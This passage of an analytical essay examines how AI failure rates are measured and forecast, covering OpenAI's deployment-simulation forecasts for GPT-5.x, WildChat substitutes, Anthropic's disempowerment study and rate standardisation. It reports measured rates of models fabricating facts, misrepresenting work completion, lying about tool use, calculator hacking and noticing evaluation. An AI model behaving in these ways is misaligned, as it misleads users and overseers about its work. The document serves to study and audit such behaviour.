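The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, dated August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the real rates were already available, but they fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

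### Forecasts and outcomes

The 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three models, had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is about 7 or 15.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among nine kinds of disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them. The hard prompts in OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" collection did so for seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 and the hard prompts for 16.

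Both methods were right in seven of the 13 cases and both were wrong in one, so the gap between 12 and seven comes from only five cases. Three of those five concern extremism, where the hard prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no direction. Nine of the 13 cases are also retrospective. The result favours simulation, but 13 cases are too few to establish an accuracy of 92%. Even if we treat the cases as independent, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 64% to 99.8%.

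Williams and colleagues also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with simply reusing the rates of GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test of whether it was more accurate gave p = 0.66. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% but leaves out this comparison.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2. Sampling error can't explain the gap. The GPT-5.2 sample held about 200,000 conversations, so the forecast was based on three or four flagged replies, but the upper end of its 95% interval is only about 5 per 100,000.

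### Why a correlation of 0.91 can hide large errors

The observed rates for GPT-5.4 run from 2.2 per 100,000, for stating that it is being evaluated, to 322.3 for fabricated facts, a range of almost 150-fold. Forecasts that are wrong by a factor of three still put each kind of misbehaviour in roughly the right part of that range, so the correlation stays high. The correlation is also not affected by constant bias, and would still have been 0.91 if every forecast had been ten times higher.

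Reusing old rates gives a high correlation for the same reason, because failures that were common in one model tend to be common in the next. The published rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 are enough to compare the two approaches:

| Accuracy for GPT-5.4, 20 kinds of misbehaviour | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rates reused |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with realised rates, logarithmic scale | 0.88 | 0.87 |
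| Median error, as a factor | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Forecasts within a factor of two | 15 | 13 |
| Largest error, as a factor | 21 | 5 |

A high correlation across different kinds of failure is therefore weak evidence that a method can predict what a new model will change.

The formal test used a score that depends much more on common failures than on rare ones. The score measures how surprising the observed count is under each forecast. For a rare failure with realised rate q and forecast p, the penalty per reply, compared with a perfect forecast, is approximately:

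q × ln(q/p) − q + p

The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which gives a penalty of about 105 per 100,000. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5, but its penalty is only 2.5 per 100,000 because extremism is rare.

The comparison with the old rates depends mostly on three kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation did much worse for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better for lying about tools. To find the p-value, the researchers reversed the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average was at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average. These three differences are so large that the simulation could have reached p < 0.05 only by doing better on all three. The p-value of 0.66 therefore gives no evidence that simulation is better, but it doesn't show that the methods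 are equally good.

The simulation was more accurate than the old rates for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. But the old rates were almost certain to do badly in the first group, because it includes only cases where reusing them is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

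A stronger argument for simulation is that rates from a previous model can't predict a new kind of failure. If the previous model never misbehaved in a certain way, its rate of zero would be the prediction for the next model. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared in GPT-5.1.

### The order of the commonest failures

A company might use the forecasts to decide which failure to fix first. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the four most common failures in GPT-5.4, with each one's rank among all 20 in brackets.

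| Failure | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 (1) | 127.2 (4) | 322.3 (1) |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 (2) | 281.2 (2) | 259.1 (2) |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 (3) | 339.0 (1) | 246.8 (3) |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 (5) | 198.2 (3) | 206.8 (4) |

The simulation correctly predicted which four failures would be most common, but not their order. It ranked fabricated facts fourth and concealing uncertainty first, when they were actually first and third. The old rates had the top three in the right order but did not indicate that lying about tools would become three times as common, which the simulation predicted almost exactly.

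The realised order is itself partly uncertain. In a sample of 700,000, the gap between second and third place is about 1.4 standard errors, too small to rank one above the other. Fabricated facts lead by almost seven standard errors, but measurement error may be a bigger problem there than sampling error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives for fabricated facts, and more of them for one model than another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the judge for this failure is known to be less precise.

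### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live system, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with one more simulation, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own conversations. Any difference between that simulation and real GPT-5.4 traffic comes from the environment. Any difference between GPT-5.4's simulated replies to the old conversations and to its own comes from the conversations. The total error is the product of the two:

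forecast ÷ realised rate = (simulated on old conversations ÷ simulated on own conversations) × (simulated on own conversations ÷ realised rate)

The two errors can cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be correct despite both errors.

Most of the large errors came from the environment. If the environment had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the simulated replies, which differed from the live system's. They have since changed this.

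This is encouraging, because a company can measure the environment's error before a release by simulating a model that is already in use. It can then correct the forecast:

corrected forecast = old model's realised rate × (new model's simulated rate ÷ old model's simulated rate)

For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000, but the realised rate was 56.0. The simulation of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5, so the corrected forecast is 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, compared with a realised rate of 63.4. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content for which both models' simulated rates are public, the correction reduces the median error from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.25. Reusing the old rates gives a median error of 1.4. The correction would need testing on another release, because this calculation covers only nine rates and uses outcomes that are already known. It would also do little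 for a new failure, because the old model's rates would be close to zero.

Changes in what people ask are harder to correct for. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks may partly explain this. Their GPT-5.2 conversations ran from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 and ended more than a month before GPT-5.4's release. They now think more recent ones may have been better. Even recent conversations would not help with a new product feature. If a new model can make purchases for its users, for example, the old conversations will contain few requests to buy anything.

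Tools raise a different problem, because an unreleased model can't safely delete files or send messages on live systems during a test. For coding agents, the researchers had another language model simulate each tool's responses. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge then tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without this extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions in this environment, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions.

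### Corrections made after the outcomes were known

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the paper notes that its main analysis does not use the forecasts filed before the release. The researchers filed those on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two errors.

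| Version | Closer than GPT-5.2's rates | p-value | Closer than hard prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

One error was that the researchers miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the old rates look like a much worse guide to GPT-5.4 than they were. Correcting it reversed the sign of the average difference, so the old rates were the better guide on average.

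The other error was in the formula that turned failures on the hard prompts into forecasts. Correcting it made those forecasts more accurate and weakened the case for simulation. Williams and colleagues say the final p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

Both corrections went against the researchers' own method, so there is little reason to suspect that they adjusted the analysis to get a better result. But the corrections also show how fragile the formal tests are. The tests cover only 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a few of these dominate the score, so one wrong entry can determine which method looks better.

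### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside the company can't run this simulation because they don't have its recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat conversations could be used instead. Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The judge labelled the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and they compared the rates with those in each model's real traffic.

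In 95% of cases, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. If WildChat gives a rate of 20 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 220 per 100,000. An estimate this rough can distinguish a very rare failure from a very common one, but it can't show whether a model meets a target of, say, 50 per 100,000.

The correlation between WildChat rates and real ones was 0.65, and the wide range of rates raises it, as it does the 0.91. A stricter test is whether WildChat ranks the models correctly on each kind of misbehaviour. Across 18 kinds, the average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For comparison, swapping the first and third of five models gives a correlation of 0.6 and puts three of the ten possible pairs in the wrong order. Williams and colleagues found something similar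 with three of the models, where WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. This is clearly better than chance, but an auditor who used it to choose between two models would be wrong more than a third of the time.

Forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat. If a company has published the previous model's rates, reusing them may be more accurate than simulating on WildChat. GPT-5.2's rates, used as a forecast for GPT-5.4, were off by a factor of about 1.8 on average (geometric mean). A WildChat simulation is most useful when there are no published rates to reuse.

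### Agents and hidden reasoning

WildChat should be least useful for failures that involve tools or long tasks, because it contains little of either. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. They classed six kinds of misbehaviour as agent-related, including lying about tools and misrepresenting whether work was finished, and report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest.

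The average error factor of 37 for agent-related misalignment is hard to reconcile with another figure in the same post, an average error factor of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment. Six of the eight kinds are agent-related. If those six average 37, the average for all eight would be at least 28, even if the other two forecasts were perfect (an error factor of 1). The two figures must come from different kinds of average, and a few extreme errors may account for most of the 37.

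Sheahan and Carroll also found that the agent-related forecasts were significantly worse on the score that penalises surprising counts. But that score gives more weight to common failures, and the four most common failures in GPT-5.4 are all agent-related. WildChat is very plausibly a poor guide to agents, given what it contains, but it is unclear how much worse the agent-related forecasts are than the others.

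Outside researchers usually can't see a model's written reasoning either. To find out how much this matters, both studies repeated the WildChat test with the reasoning hidden from the judge.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Kinds of misbehaviour tracked | 20 | 19 |
| Average error for misalignment, reasoning visible | 2.5 | 3.6 |
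| Average error for misalignment, reasoning hidden | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The figures differ because the post covers two more models and has a slightly different list of misbehaviour. In both studies, hiding the reasoning made the forecasts somewhat worse. Williams and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but there were too few kinds of misalignment for this to show that reasoning is unimportant.

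The averages also hide large differences between failures. The error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled when the judge could not see the model's reasoning. The definition of fabricated facts depends on that reasoning, so a judge that cannot see it measures something else, even if the resulting rate is similar. An outside auditor's estimates are more reliable for failures that are visible in the reply, such as claiming to have had experiences in the physical world.

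### What OpenAI has validated so far

All of these results concern one company's models in one product, and the ChatGPT samples had the exclusions described earlier. WildChat's conversations are also with ChatGPT models, though older ones. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat would predict failure rates as well for other companies' models.

The same judge also labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so its mistakes can make the two rates look more alike than they are. For example, a failure might occur in 20 of every 100,000 simulated replies and 60 of every 100,000 real ones. If the judge catches them all but also wrongly flags 100 replies per 100,000 in both sets, the measured rates are 120 and 160. The forecast then appears to be off by a factor of 1.3, when the true factor is 3. The studies show how well one measurement predicts another made with the same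 judge, but assessing how well it predicts failures that people would recognise requires the hand checks described earlier.

OpenAI has continued to use the method, but its later system cards have added little validation. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, included forecasts based on GPT-5.4 conversations and called the process experimental, with "sometimes significant biases". Three months later, the GPT-5.6 card said that the company could not fairly check those forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. The changes probably had a large effect on the forecasts. The GPT-5.5 card forecast harassment in 56 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.5, while the GPT-5.6 card forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models.

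The July card checked the simulated environment by having GPT-5.5 rewrite replies in its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misalignment were too large. The check did not measure how people's requests change after a release.

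OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) simulates 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, not to forecast a rate for the public. The evidence that models don't notice the simulation is weaker than in the earlier test, which simulated GPT-5.5. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. A judge mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, further from 50% than the 49.5% in the earlier test, which used a different judge. However, OpenAI found that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored almost equally often in simulated and real sessions.

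GPT-5.4 is the only model for which OpenAI has published both forecasts fixed before anyone saw the outcomes and a full comparison with those outcomes. No other company appears to have published a similar test. A company with its own logs could do this by running its models on WildChat, labelling the replies with the judge it already uses on real traffic, and reporting the rates for both WildChat and real traffic. It would not need to release any private conversations.

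## Can failure rates be compared between models, companies and periods?

A deployment's failure rate depends both on how the model behaves and on what people ask it to do. A model that fails less often at every task can therefore still have the higher overall rate. Suppose people use two deployments only for coding and personal advice:

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, share of conversations | 90% | 50% |
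| Personal advice, share of conversations | 10% | 50% |
| Coding failures per 100,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Advice failures per 100,000 | 200 | 150 |
| All failures per 100,000 | 29 | 79 |

B fails less often than A at both tasks, but its total failure rate is higher (0.079% compared with 0.029%) because half of its conversations are about personal advice, where both models fail far more often. Australian health surveys from 2004–05 contain a real example of this effect. Indigenous Australians had more long-term circulatory disease than the general population in every age group over 24, but their overall rate was lower (12% compared with 18%) because they were younger on average.

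### Separating behaviour from mix

Let r be a deployment's failure rate for a task, and w the share of its conversations about that task. The difference between the two totals is then:

total B − total A = Σ ½(w_A + w_B) × (r_B − r_A) + Σ ½(r_A + r_B) × (w_B − w_A)

The sum containing r_B − r_A is the part due to the models' behaviour, with the mix of uses held at the average of the two deployments. The sum containing w_B − w_A is the part due to the mix, with the failure rates held at their average. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955. In the example, per 100,000 conversations:

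behaviour: 0.7 × (8 − 10) + 0.3 × (150 − 200) = −16.4

mix: 9 × (0.5 − 0.9) + 175 × (0.5 − 0.1) = +66.4

Together they give the difference of 50. B's better behaviour lowers its rate by 16.4, but its mix of uses raises it by 66.4.

Counts of different failures within one test can also mislead, because the test may check for some failures more often than others. *Harness-IF* (2026), which tests whether coding agents follow instructions, recorded 3.7 times as many cases of agents doing too little as doing too much. But it checked for the first failure 27,306 times and the second 8,443 times. The failure rates were 23.8% and 20.8%, so most of the difference in counts came from the number of checks.

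### Standardisation

Standardisation recalculates both totals as if the two deployments had the same mix of uses, using the reweighting described earlier for a single log.

| Mix applied to both | A, per 100,000 | B, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A's mix (90% coding) | 29.0 | 22.2 |
| Average mix (70% coding) | 67.0 | 50.6 |
| B's mix (50% coding) | 105.0 | 79.0 |

B's failure rate is about a quarter lower than A's under either mix. The choice of mix matters more when each model is better at some tasks. If B failed in 20 of every 100,000 coding conversations instead of 8, its overall rate would be higher than A's under A's mix (33 compared with 29 per 100,000) but lower under its own (85 compared with 105). An analyst who chose the mix after seeing the results could therefore choose which model looked better.

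Standardisation requires failure rates for each task from both deployments, using the same task categories, unit of count and judge. If B's developer publishes only its overall failure rate and its mix of tasks, a weaker comparison is still possible. Applying A's failure rates to B's mix gives an expected 105 failures per 100,000. B has 79, or 75% of that. Epidemiologists compare death rates in the same way.

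Standardisation also needs large samples. With 100,000 conversations from each deployment, A's rate is 26 higher under B's mix, but the standard error of that difference is 24 because A's sample contains only about 20 advice failures. The correct comparison therefore isn't statistically significant. The raw totals misleadingly make B look worse, and their difference of 50 is statistically significant, at 4.8 standard errors.

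Broad categories can hide further differences in the mix of requests. "Personal advice" might mean choosing a university in one deployment and leaving a violent partner in the other, and the formula would wrongly attribute the effect of that difference to model behaviour. The model can also affect the mix. People who get good advice may come back with harder problems, so a better model could have a higher total failure rate.

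### Changes between GPT-5 releases

Comparing releases of one company's model avoids some of these problems because the product and the judge can stay the same. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT traffic.

| Disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
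| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Six of the nine rates rose between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Hate more than tripled, while both kinds of wrongdoing fell by more than half.

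The largest relative change was in extremism, where the failure rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5 to 2.0 for GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report this as a 17.9-fold rise, after adding half a failure to each count. Their appendix lists roughly 200,000 conversations for each release. If each conversation contributed one reply, the counts closest to these rates would be zero for GPT-5 and four for GPT-5.1.

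We can calculate an interval for the ratio from the share of all flagged replies that came from GPT-5.1. If the two samples are the same size and the true ratio is R, the expected share is R/(1 + R). If all four flagged replies came from GPT-5.1, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share is 40% to 100%. The ratio could then be anything above 0.66, so we couldn't rule out a fall in the rate.

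But as noted earlier, the published rates must come from more replies than that. With a million replies from each release, the counts would be 20 and 1, and the interval would run from 3.2 to about 830. The rise would be real, but its size almost unknown.

The rise in extremism also stands out because it is the largest relative change of the 27 in the table, and a small increase can produce a large ratio when the starting rate is close to zero. Extremism rose by 1.9 per 100,000, while harassment rose by 38.4. Even with only 200,000 replies per release, the 2.2-fold rise in harassment has an interval of about 1.6 to 3.0.

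### Variation within one release

A real change in the rate may not come from the new model, because rates also vary from week to week under the same model. Across the kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the median variation within a release was larger than the median change between adjacent releases. Above the 75th percentile, however, changes between releases were larger than variation within a release.

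An ordinary-sized change after a release is therefore weak evidence that the new model behaves differently.

Chance probably explains some of the weekly variation, in addition to the updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations cover almost 14 weeks, or about 15,000 a week. At 5.6 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies, there would be less than one failure a week if each conversation had one reply. With five replies per conversation, the average would be about four, and chance alone could easily produce two failures one week and six the next. The researchers left out weeks with less than half the median sample size, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

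Deployment simulation, in which a model writes new replies to stored conversations, can separate a change in the model from a change in the conversations. The simulated rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 allow a rough split:

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5, own conversations | GPT-5.1, GPT-5's conversations | GPT-5.1, own conversations | Rates in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
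| Hate | 12.2 | 20.2 | 37.9 | 11.4 to 38.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 26.1 | 14.3 | 14.8 | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Harassment | 27.5 | 38.6 | 34.2 | 32.0 to 70.4 |

On the same conversations, GPT-5.1 produced hateful content 1.7 times as often as GPT-5. The newer conversations raised GPT-5.1's rate by a further factor of 1.9. The new model and the new conversations contributed about equally to the rise in hate. However, with 200,000 replies per simulation, each factor could be as low as 1.0 to 1.3 or as high as 2.7. The fall in violent wrongdoing came almost entirely from the model. The simulation reproduced only a small part of the rise in harassment, leaving the rest unexplained.

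Even this split does not fully separate the effect of users from the effect of models, because the later conversations include GPT-5.1's earlier replies. For example, a model that plays along with a hateful joke may get more requests of the same kind.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Comparisons between companies are harder, because companies usually measure different things. In January 2026, Anthropic published the largest study of its own users' conversations to report rates of this kind. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could undermine a person's own judgment in one of three ways:

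- Reality distortion: the person could form false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a delusion.
- Value judgment distortion: the person leaves moral judgments to Claude.
- Action distortion: the person leaves personal decisions or actions to Claude, such as what to write to a partner.

They measured potential because a transcript rarely shows whether someone came to harm. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary:

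| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The three kinds rank in opposite orders at the moderate and severe levels, so "the most common form of disempowerment" has no single answer.

Sampling error is small. The severe reality distortion rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, which gives an interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.080% if the conversations are independent. The judge adds much more uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales, 350 labels in all. The judge chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

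Agreement within one level is weak evidence that a severe rate is accurate, because a moderate case labelled severe still counts as agreement. Moderate reality distortion is more than five times as common as severe. If the judge labelled one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the cases it labelled severe. A sample of fifty conversations, in which the researchers included extra severe cases, is too small to rule this out.

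The screening step makes the rates somewhat too low. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it wrongly removed about 12% of those with a moderate or severe problem. It removed 78% of all conversations in that test but 93% in the main sample, so the share of real cases it missed in the main sample could be different. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise measurement.

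The rates also depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, although the chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations.

The mix of subjects could therefore produce a large difference between two companies. Claude's moderate and severe rates for the three kinds add up to an overall rate between about 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on how much the kinds overlap. Moving five percentage points of traffic from software to relationships would raise that rate by almost 0.4 percentage points, or roughly a fifth to two fifths, even if Claude's behavior stayed the same.

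### Claude's rates and ChatGPT's

Anthropic found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of Claude conversations, and OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted people over a week and looked for signs of a condition, while Anthropic counted conversations and assessed how each might affect the user's beliefs, even if the user was well.

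Converting between the share of conversations flagged and the share of users flagged requires knowing how many flagged conversations each flagged person had, and the same problem applies to OpenAI's own rates for users and messages. If people average ten conversations a week, 0.076% of conversations would mean 0.76% of weekly users if every flagged conversation came from a different person, but only 0.076% if each flagged person had ten flagged conversations.

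OpenAI's later measure of replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs is closer in subject. Williams and colleagues found 5.2 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, while Anthropic's severe rate is 76 conversations per 100,000. This roughly 15-fold difference is not a reliable comparison of the models, because Anthropic's rate counts whole conversations, which can give the model dozens of chances to fail, while OpenAI's judge labelled only one reply. Anthropic's definition is also wider, since it includes fabricated information and unfounded medical claims. The two measures also used different judges and covered different months and users.

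Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary between companies because models behave differently and attract different people. They published their judge's instructions for others to use. If another company applied them to its own log, both companies would be using the same definitions, but they would still have to standardise their rates by subject.

The study's most quoted numbers are extrapolations. The researchers calculated that a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* links these numbers to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The paper mentions ChatGPT in a footnote to argue that 100 million is conservative, but the calculation does not use ChatGPT's user or conversation counts.

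A calculation based on ChatGPT's traffic could give a very different number from 76,000. ChatGPT received 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If its conversations averaged five messages, that would be 520 million conversations a day, and Claude's rate would imply about 395,000 severe cases a day. But there is no reason to think Claude's rate applies to ChatGPT, because the rate depends so much on the subject and the model. The 76,000 figure illustrates how a small rate adds up at a large scale, and is not an estimate for any real product.

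### The rise in rated conversations

In its summary, Anthropic also says that potentially disempowering conversations are becoming more common. The evidence comes from a different sample, made up of conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers used these because Anthropic keeps them for longer than Claude's ordinary conversations. They analysed about 43,000 for each month from October 2024 to October 2025, and fewer from November.

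The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued gradually for several months, which the new models alone would not easily explain.

Sharma and colleagues found that the riskiest subjects became more common among rated conversations, which would raise the overall rate by itself. But the rates within those subjects rose too, so the changing mix of subjects can't account for the whole increase. Changes in users, rather than the models, could still explain the rest. People may have become more willing to discuss personal crises, or different people may have started giving ratings.

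Another explanation they offer is that better models get fewer complaints about simple mistakes, so disempowering conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. The share of ratings that were thumbs-down fell from 24.3% in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. If complaints fell while the number of positive ratings stayed the same, the total would shrink by roughly 10%, and a fixed number of disempowering conversations would make up a share about 11% larger. Fewer complaints alone would produce only a small rise, though people may also have stopped giving Claude a thumbs-up for routine work they now take for granted.

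Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average, so more of these conversations could also have entered the sample if users began clicking thumbs up more often. The researchers say they can't identify the cause of the trend and describe it as a reason for further monitoring. These data don't show that Claude became more disempowering, or even that such conversations became more common among all users.

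### The same prompts for every model

Giving every model the same prompts removes differences in what users ask. This is in effect standardisation, with the prompt collection as the common mix. It also makes comparisons more precise, because prompts on which both models fail, or both succeed, don't affect the difference. Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 prompts. Both fail on 400, only the first fails on 100, and only the second fails on 200. Their failure rates differ by one percentage point, with a standard error of 0.17 points, compared with 0.32 if each model had answered its own random sample of 10,000 prompts.

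Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, compared periods by having four recent models answer the messages from 2,000 single-message conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The original ChatGPT replies failed 41.7% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the newer models. Failures included any reply that missed what the user wanted, even if the user didn't complain. The failure rate in their main sample was 63%, but that sample also included longer conversations, so comparing the new replies with it would have exaggerated the improvement.

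The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, also one of the four models. Potts and Sudhof argue that it can reliably find failures in the old replies because it is far more capable than the models that wrote them. It has no such advantage over itself or comparable models, so it may miss more failures in their replies. It would have to miss about three quarters of those failures to explain the whole drop, which seems unlikely, but the true improvement could be smaller than measured.

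They also report that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of labels when both read a shared list of warning signs instead of the conversations. When they read only the conversations, they agreed on 86%. The first figure is higher partly because both judges read the same list, which could have left out failures that neither judge would then see.

To compare companies, Sheahan and Carroll sent the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI, where they work. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of failures. The models answered through their APIs, so the results describe the models and not the complete products, which may have extra instructions and safety filters.

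They compared their ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to test for serious misbehaviour such as deception and evading oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both. These figures are consistent with one model moving two places while the others kept their order.

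This is surprising, because ordinary questions from 2023 give a model few opportunities to deceive its overseers. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is correct. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency to behave safely that also applies in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, which both methods would detect.

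The sample size gives the second explanation some support. By the rule of three, a test with 10,000 prompts can miss failures that occur in up to 30 of every 100,000 replies, so the WildChat ranking must depend mostly on common faults. To test this explanation, researchers could compare the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for serious misbehaviour alone. If the agreement fell sharply, shared common faults would be the better explanation.

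Model age may also explain part of the agreement. The models span several generations, and newer ones tend to do better under both methods. Two tests that mostly rank newer models above older ones could produce similar overall rankings but still differ on which of today's best models is safer. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some model names in the Petri ranking from release dates.

The judge, GPT-5.4, is made by OpenAI, one of the companies in the ranking. OpenAI trains its models on similar policies, so GPT-5.4 may be more lenient towards replies that follow those policies, a risk that Sheahan and Carroll compare to "marking its own homework". They repeated the judging with OpenAI's o3, and the two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.971, with only five of 105 pairs in a different order, but o3 could share the same bias.

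The agreement with Petri is better evidence against favouritism, because the rival company that made Petri has no obvious reason to favour OpenAI's models. If GPT-5.4 had moved those models far up its ranking, more than two of the 55 pairs should be in a different order in the two rankings. This check covers the order of only 11 of the 15 models, not their failure rates. A judge that was lenient towards OpenAI's models could halve their measured failure rate without changing the ranking if the gaps between models were wide enough. Judges from several companies, with people checking a sample of replies from each model, would give a better test of the rates themselves.

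## How should such frequencies be reported?

The rates for Claude and ChatGPT were hard to compare partly because each company chose its own unit, definition and period. Better reporting would let readers see what each company measured, even if the measures still differed. Analysts usually have most of the information needed for this by the time they have calculated the rate.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
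|---|---|
| Definition, with borderline examples | A name such as "fabricated facts" can leave out most of the false statements a reader would expect it to cover. |
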